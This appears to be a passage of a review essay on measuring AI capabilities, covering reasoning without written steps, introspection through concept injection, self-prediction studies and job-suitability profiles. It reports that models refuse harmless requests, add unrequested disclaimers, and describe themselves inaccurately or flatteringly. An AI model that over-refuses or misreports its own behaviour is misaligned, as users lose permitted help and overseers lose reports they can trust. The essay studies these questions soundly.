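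Small models barely have the capability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave its models three sentences stating people's birth years, three saying that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that required two of these sentences. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing.

It is an open question whether measuring unwritten reasoning improves predictions beyond what measures of general capability provide. Scores have mostly risen with general progress, but not always, since Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. *Physics of Language Models* also gives a reason to expect some added value: a model that takes two reasoning steps for each one it writes could in principle reason twice as deeply in the same length of text. Whether models gain this depth in practice still has to be measured.

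A person doing mental arithmetic can take as many silent steps as time allows, but a language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. No human test has that restriction, though a very short time limit would imitate it.

### Reporting on internal states

Language models readily describe their own thinking because they learned from a great deal of text in which people describe theirs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a description that reflects real introspection. The description must be accurate. It must also depend on the model's internal state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. That influence must occur inside the network, because a model that infers its state by rereading its own output is using only information available to any other reader. Finally, the model must register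 that it is in the state before reporting it, which Lindsey could test only indirectly.

The experiments used concept injection. Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it processed text in capital letters, and subtracted the activations for a control prompt. The difference represents capital letters. Lindsey then added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the answer. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best injection layer and strength, and other models succeeded less often.

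The wording of a prompt can greatly change a test's result. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model's probability of reporting an injection was 0.3% when there had been one and 0.2% when there had not. With an explanation in the prompt of how a model might have access to its earlier states, the first figure rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A tester who used only the plain question would have concluded that the model lacked the capability.

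It is less clear what the successes measure. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in an experiment with only normal and injected trials, "something was injected" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials that left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Two open models that had passed the original test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often labelled these trials as injections too. Even when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. The models may have been detecting oddity in general. A simple rule that flags overly large activations could do that, and few people would call it introspection.

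Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked a model which of nine sentences had been altered internally. The fully trained 32-billion-parameter model was right 89.6% of the time, but a simple classifier that read the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time. The classifier had already reached 98.3% early in training, when the model itself was at chance, and it even beat chance on untrained networks with random weights. The altered sentence evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model could locate it without broad access to its own workings. When the researchers altered layer 6 instead of layer 0, the model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

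*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found the opposite failure in open models, which could not report changes to their activations even though the necessary information was present. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence separated real changes from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647, where guessing would score 0.5.

Models clearly differ on these tests, but the results so far do not show that models that are better at detection are better at anything else. In a sense, the monkeys that declined memory tests were also reporting on an internal state. There is no standard human version of concept injection, although neurosurgeons do something similar when they stimulate an awake patient's brain and ask what the patient notices.

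### Knowing facts about oneself

A model can correctly state that it is a language model because its training included that sentence, so a quiz on such facts measures ordinary knowledge. A more demanding test requires the model to predict its own behaviour, to check whether its knowledge of itself goes beyond its knowledge of AI models in general.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran that test on 12 models and nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, in each school or university subject. The researchers asked the models to predict their own rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. The correlation was 0.04 when the models were given only a description of the situation. Showing them the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but other sources of prediction did as well or better.

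| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, shown the items | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, shown the items | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, shown the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The models' answers reflected something of how AI assistants behave in general, but almost nothing of how each model differs from the others. Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour barely better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 versus 0.25). Addressing the model as "you" in the question mainly made its answers more flattering.

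Few studies of any candidate capability measure incremental validity directly, but this one does. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what the other models' behaviour already predicted, a model's self-predictions from the items still correlated at 0.12 with its behaviour. That is above zero, but it would include any skill at reading the items that the other models lacked. Leading models did not report on themselves significantly better than small ones, so there is also little sign that systems differ in this ability.

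Training can produce some self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the first model's record. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on their own records, the models improved on the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so they had partly learned to predict how they used to behave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that this kind of privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

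### Copies and imitations

A company can run a hundred copies of one model at once, which it cannot do with an employee. The relevant capability would be dividing a job among the copies, giving each the information it needs and combining the results. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may be able to call on other AI systems, but they do not treat this as a separate faculty.

One way to measure how well a system divides work among copies of itself is to compare the time the copies take with the best possible time. If a fifth of a job has to happen in sequence, ten copies need at least 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 28%, of the time one copy needs. The closer the copies get to 28%, the better the system divides work. Copies also differ from human colleagues in sharing the same gaps in knowledge. If three copies are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right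 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 90%, of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, voting doesn't improve accuracy. Delegation among people is already well studied, so to count as peculiar to machines, this skill would have to involve something specific to copies. The case for that currently rests more on argument than on measurement.

Imitating many different people is easier to test, because real people can supply the correct answers. The test has to reward models for capturing differences between individuals. If half a group would rate a film 2 and the other half 4, a model that answers 3 for everybody matches the average exactly but imitates no one. The study of "digital twins" described earlier, in which models answered a questionnaire as particular people, found that different models produced different patterns of answers. But predicting how someone else would answer is a familiar part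 of social cognition, and actors and novelists do it too. Models can imitate a remarkable number of people, but this is a familiar capability at an unusual level.

### Searching for capabilities nobody has named

All the candidates so far came from intuition. Researchers can find others by looking for patterns in scores that known capabilities don't explain. They predict each model's score on each test from its levels on known capabilities, subtract the prediction from the actual score, and look for groups of tests on which the same models repeatedly score above or below their predictions. If one model does 10 points better than expected at counting letters, solving crosswords and reading text maps, and as expected everywhere else, those tests may have something in common. Researchers found "Claudiness" in the Epoch index in much this way.

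Blandfort and Pawar give a formula for how much is left to find. If r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow, the share specific to the model is

1 − (r / c)².

With r at 0.6 and c at 0.9, the share peculiar to a model is 56%. In the data, this share ranged from about 4% for which subjects are hard for a model to about 97% for following company rules in long tasks with tools. The share is an upper limit on how much self-knowledge a model could have. A large share on one test counts as a capability only if it also appears on other tests and in different answer formats.

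#### Tests invented by models

Researchers can only find patterns in the tests they have, so some have tried letting models invent new tests. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one model as a "scientist" and another, or the same one, as its subject. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks as code, including instructions and a scoring rule. It checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the new family with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it is not "interestingly new". The subject attempts the surviving tasks several times, and the program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

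With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new task families in 25 groups, at about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o could solve a new logic puzzle with 17 clues, yet could fail to carry out three text edits in a row. When asked to reverse a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not replace "dog". About a fifth of proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

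People judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scoring mostly agreed with human scoring, though it was slightly generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks. One task asked GPT-4o to describe a solid from its front, side and top views. Read literally, the front view is seven units tall and the side view five, so no such solid exists. GPT-4o described one anyway, and Lu and colleagues present its answer as an example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

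The method finds new tasks, which do not necessarily require new capabilities. It forms the 25 groups by comparing task descriptions, but two puzzles with similar descriptions may need different capabilities, and a legal question and a crossword may need the same one. The results also depend on which model acts as the scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested the same GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new task families in 46 groups, including some on quantum-inspired biology and invented languages. To infer capabilities from the tasks, researchers would have to give them to many models and look for patterns that known capabilities do not explain. Lu and colleagues made a small start by giving GPT-4o's tasks to a much weaker Llama model. Nearly all the tasks it succeeded at were ones GPT-4o could also do, as would be expected if there were a single general capability.

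#### Questionnaires built from models' own answers

Human personality questionnaires work badly on models, perhaps because they measure the wrong traits. To find out, Contreras wrote 300 items about things models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. The results are in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (June 2026).

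Factor analysis of the answers gave five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None of them matched a trait from the human Big Five. The questionnaire did well on the usual internal checks. The same factors reappeared when Contreras split the data in half, and leaving out any one developer's models changed little except, in one case, verbosity.

Contreras then compared the models' answers with their behaviour. The models responded to 20 ordinary requests, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the 2,500 responses on the same five factors. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09. For guardedness, which people rated most consistently, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded.

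Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings. Those ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, so even a perfect self-description could not have correlated with them above about √0.31, or 0.56. But models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably more words.

So the human wording was not the main cause of the gap. The five factors vary between models and do not come from a human test, but they describe models' self-reports and predict little else. Even if they did predict behaviour, they would be propensities rather than capabilities.

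The same data bear on another candidate, giving stable answers. One might measure this by how often a model gives the same answer when a tester repeats or rewords a question. The models' questionnaire scores were very steady across repeated runs, with correlations of at least 0.965. But when Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the questionnaire, with an average correlation of −0.07. A single score for stability would hide that a model can be stable across repeated runs but not across types of question.

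Users can learn something from a model's stability that they can't learn from its accuracy, since a model that always solves the same 70% of questions is more predictable than one with a 70% chance on every question. Nobody has established that stability on one kind of task predicts stability on another. Psychologists have long measured how consistently people answer, by repeating a test or giving a second version of it.

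### Old capabilities under odd conditions

A sceptic can say that every candidate is a human capability under odd conditions. On this view, a model that miscounts letters is like a person spelling by ear, and one that fails a chain of facts is like a person told to answer before thinking. This view has strong points. It explains why each candidate resembles a human capability, and it gives testers a reason not to mistake the effects of an awkward input for a new kind of mind. *SyntaxBench* treats tokenization as a distortion in measures of capability and recommends that testers separate out its effects.

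But it can still be worth measuring how well models cope with odd conditions. If models differ in how well they handle tokens, and the difference affects whether they can edit a table, a buyer needs to know, whatever psychologists call it. The sceptic is disputing the name. Whether the measurement is worth having depends on its incremental validity, which is how much it improves predictions made from existing measures.

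The sceptic's case is stronger against the many labels supported by little more than a benchmark. *EnigmaForge* (2026) measures "intuition", meaning success at acting on a problem that the instructions never mention. Its scores rank models differently from a test of factual accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, came second on facts and fourteenth on intuition. But a model could also score badly on intuition because it noticed the problem and waited for instructions, which would reflect a propensity rather than a lack of capability. Some of one model's low scores also coincided with a rise in technical failures.

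*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) measures "taste" by asking 14 models which of two directions in a long task turned out better. Average accuracy was 62% when the evidence was already visible, but 21% when it would emerge only after more work, below the 25% expected from guessing. TasteVal, in the previous section, uses "taste" to mean choosing experiments efficiently. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose a profile of eight dimensions, including "expressive alignment", "source integrity" and "drift monitoring", though the last sounds like something a tester does. These dimensions are hypotheses until somebody shows that they can be told apart and predict different things.

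### Which candidates pass

No candidate yet meets all three conditions. "Partly" in the last column means that a human or animal test covers part of the capability.

| Candidate | Systems differ | Adds prediction | No human or animal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR perception | Yes | Not shown | Partly |
| Direct image generation | Yes | Not shown | Partly |
| Reading text as tokens | Yes | Not shown | Partly |
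| Solving problems without written steps | Yes | Not shown | Partly |
| Reporting on internal states | Yes | Not shown | Partly |
| Knowing facts about oneself | Little sign | Very little | Fails |
| Dividing work among copies | Not shown | Not shown | Partly |
| Imitating many people | Yes | Not shown | Fails |
| Giving stable answers | Yes | Not shown | Fails |

Reading tokens and solving problems without written steps are the most promising candidates. Both come from the way language models process text, and both have tests with right answers. They have not yet been tested for incremental validity, but researchers could do this by adding two ratings to each ADeLe item. One would measure how much the item depends on individual characters, and the other how many steps a model must finish before it writes anything. If the added ratings improved predictions on new benchmarks, the candidates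 would have shown incremental validity.

The character rating would cause a separate problem, because ADeLe gives an item the same demands for every model, but a word split into nine pieces for one model and five for another makes different demands on them.

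## Whether capability profiles predict performance at work

A capability profile, like a measure of a single capability, is worth having only if it improves predictions. Most users mainly need to predict whether a system can do a particular job. An employer could compare the system's profile with the job's requirements, or skip the profile and test the system on a sample of the work.

A profile could help even an employer who already knows the success rate. Suppose system A gets 10% of an insurer's letters wrong, all of them letters about several claims, while system B gets 5% wrong with no pattern. The insurer can give letters about several claims to its staff and leave the rest to A. With B, staff have to check every letter or accept the mistakes. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason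 that being able to predict failures matters more than a high success rate.

### Breaking jobs into capabilities

Work tasks and AI benchmarks look very different, but they can require the same abilities. A program that plays draughts well has to plan, for example, and so do many workers. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) links 59 work tasks to 328 benchmarks through a list of fourteen abilities that Hernández-Orallo, a co-author, had helped to compile.

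Six researchers marked the abilities that each task could not do without, and an ability counted if at least two of them chose it. Calculating prices required only quantitative and logical reasoning. Negotiating and resolving conflicts required seven abilities, including planning, communication and understanding other people. Tolan and colleagues combined these judgements with surveys of what workers do, which gave each of 119 occupations a share for every ability. An occupation's exposure to AI is then

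exposure = Σ (ability's share of the occupation × ability's share of AI research).

If a job is 60% comprehension and 40% navigation, and these abilities receive 15% and 2% of research activity, its exposure is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.10. Doctors and teachers had higher exposure scores than cleaners and waiters.

Tolan and colleagues' formula uses how often news stories, papers and other documents mentioned each benchmark, and contains no measure of how well AI performs. They chose mentions because they thought that rates of progress on different benchmarks were not comparable. Over about a decade, the board game Go received more than five times as many mentions as ImageNet, the best-known test of recognising objects in photographs. The exposure scores also correlated only loosely with three earlier measures (below 0.5). AI was then too rare in workplaces for anyone to check which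 measure was right.

The mapping also records only whether a task requires an ability, so a short email and a long contract can count equally as comprehension. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) added levels by publishing nine scales that run from 1, for problems AI solved long ago, to 5, for everything a human can do in the scale's domain. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 experts developed the scales, using test results where they existed and their own judgement elsewhere.

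The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition and critical thinking, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. Users can compare these levels with a job's requirements. For example, the OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* tentatively judges that adapting lessons to different pupils requires level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI is therefore two levels short in language and problem solving, and three levels short in social interaction.

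An employer could not buy a system with this profile, because each rating describes the best AI of any kind for that capability. Creativity is rated 3 partly because of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while language models are typically at level 2. The ratings date from November 2024, before GPT-5. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, but its overview still gives the old levels.

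In 2026 the OECD published an index of the gap between AI's capability levels and each occupation's requirements. According to OECD (2026), the gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for work that requires contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility. The index may help a government decide which occupations to watch, but the OECD describes the indicators as too broad for evaluating specific applications, so they will not help a firm choose a model.

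### Matching models to workplace tasks

In their August 2026 study, Prunty and colleagues produced a capability profile for each of six models. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated 19,535 benchmark items for the demands they make on 18 capabilities, much as in ADeLe but with a different list. Their ratings did not agree on attention or on remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both. They merged the remaining 16 capabilities into eight, because items that required one often required several others too. They then estimated the six models' levels from their right and wrong answers, using a measurement layout, the statistical method that Burden and colleagues introduced.

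The job requirements came from 410 employees in fields from warehouse work to programming. Each chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included problem solving, checking and building rapport. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five capabilities the robot would need most.

A model's suitability for an activity is the weighted geometric mean of its capability levels:

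S = θ₁^w₁ × θ₂^w₂ × … × θₙ^wₙ.

Here θ is the model's level on a capability, and w is the capability's share of the employees' points. The geometric mean lets a strength make up for part of a weakness. If two capabilities have equal weight, a model with levels of 8 and 2 scores √(8 × 2), or 4, while a model with levels of 5 and 5 scores 5. An ordinary average would give both models 5, and counting only the weakest capability would give them 2 and 5.

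The rule does not account for how much of a capability the work demands. If an activity needs level 3 on both capabilities, a model with levels 3 and 3 can do it and the model with 8 and 2 may not be able to, yet the second model gets the higher score. Prunty and colleagues asked about importance instead because rating the demands of every task in an organisation would take too long. They present the results as a guide to what is worth trying, not as probabilities of success.

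Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The other four models, which were older or smaller, had closely overlapping scores. The two leaders were also first and second in average capability, so an employer who used only the average would have picked the same model for every activity. Changing how far strengths could offset weaknesses made little difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first on 17 of the 18 activities even under extreme settings.

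This result gives little support to the idea that different jobs call for different models. Whatever the activity, the employees gave most of their points to the same few capabilities, including planning, language and factual knowledge. The models also had similar strengths and weaknesses, so almost any formula for combining the points with the models' profiles will reproduce the overall ranking. Building rapport was a partial exception because it depends more on social understanding. For that activity, GPT-4o mini moved up to first place in the lower group.

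According to the profiles, all six models were strong in language and factual knowledge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led mainly because it was better at planning and combining information. An employer could use the profiles to guess where a cheaper model would fall short, but would need to check the guess.

Several weaknesses in the data make the profiles less certain. The average level for factual knowledge was 5.6, although no item had a demand of 5, so the estimate goes beyond what the test measured. Object permanence came out lowest, but it was also the hardest to separate statistically from the other capabilities. Employees rarely chose it, perhaps because people keep track of hidden objects without noticing. A model may also do a job differently from a person, so the requirements that programmers reported for their work may not apply to a language model.

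Prunty and colleagues also tested models on their own, whereas companies increasingly use agents with tools and stored notes. A program that records where everything is can make up for a model's lack of object permanence. The model's profile would then predict a failure that the agent doesn't have.

Most importantly, nobody compared the suitability scores with results on real work. The researchers tested their method on 20 simulated systems with known profiles, and it recovered the pattern of strengths and weaknesses well (a correlation of 0.92). But the simulation used the same formula as the analysis, so it shows only that the method works if the formula is right.

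### Testing paid work directly

The rival approach tests AI systems on the work itself instead of measuring their capabilities. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the AI's version with a human's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model did at least as well as the human on just under half of the tasks.

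*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, including animations, architectural drawings and games. An agent succeeds if human graders judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

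For someone who commissions projects of this kind, these figures are better evidence than any capability profile published so far. They cover the whole job, including demands that aren't on any list of capabilities, and using them doesn't require a theory of how strengths offset weaknesses.

Results on one kind of work are much less useful for predicting performance on other kinds. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared about a month apart with a similar standard for success, yet the best score was nearly 50% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. A prediction for freelance projects based on the GDPval result would have been too high by a factor of almost 20. The freelance projects were longer, and many required video, sound or three-dimensional models, which probably explains much of the gap. Working that out requires looking at what the projects demanded, which is the information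 a capability profile is supposed to use. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of how people use AI in different occupations, adds that the tasks in work benchmarks may not match what people use AI for.

Graders can also see that a project failed without knowing why, and they need further tests to find the cause. Suppose an agent delivers an animation in which a character's coat changes colour between scenes. The model may have lost track of the colour, or it may have had no way to watch the finished video. Better notes might fix the first problem, but the second needs a new tool.

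Totals also hide differences between systems. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each completed about 50 projects. Together they could complete anywhere from about 50, in which case a client gains nothing by having both, to about 100 if they had none in common. Publishing the result for each project would show how much the two sets overlap, without any reference to capabilities.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider it essential to test a system on the actual work before deployment, even if it has been profiled on their ten cognitive faculties. They expect cognitive tests to help explain failures and guide improvements, but acknowledge that the link between the faculties and real-world performance still needs evidence. For example, a system that cannot plan should struggle with long jobs, but researchers have not yet established how closely planning scores correlate with success at them.

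### A comparison that would settle the question

The existing evidence is indirect. ADeLe's demand ratings predicted success on new benchmarks better than a single difficulty rating did, and Zhu's three factors predicted scores on work-like benchmarks slightly better than an average did. Neither result shows that a profile can predict which real projects a system will complete.

Researchers could test this with a collection like the Remote Labor Index. Before seeing any results, they would rate each project's demands on the same scales as the profiles, as Prunty and colleagues recommend for workplace tasks. They would profile each agent with the tools it will use on the job. They would then use the profiles to predict success, fitting the prediction on some kinds of projects, such as graphic design and sound editing, and testing it on others, such as architecture.

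Comparing two agents with equal total scores would be an especially clear test of capability profiles. Suppose both agents attempt 40 projects, and exactly one of them succeeds on each. A forecaster who has only the totals will pick the successful agent about half the time. Knowing how difficult each project is would not help, because both agents attempt the same ones. If a forecaster using the profiles picks the successful agent 32 times, the profiles contain useful information that the totals lack. Picking it 21 times would be no better than guessing, and guessing would produce 26 or more correct picks about 4% of the time.

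The profiles should also have to outperform a simpler method, which is to record how well each agent does on each kind of work. A client who has commissioned 50 animations can look up which agent did better. If that record predicts the next animation as well as a profile does, the client doesn't need the profile for animations. The profile would then be useful only if it predicted performance on work the client has no record of, such as a first architectural drawing.
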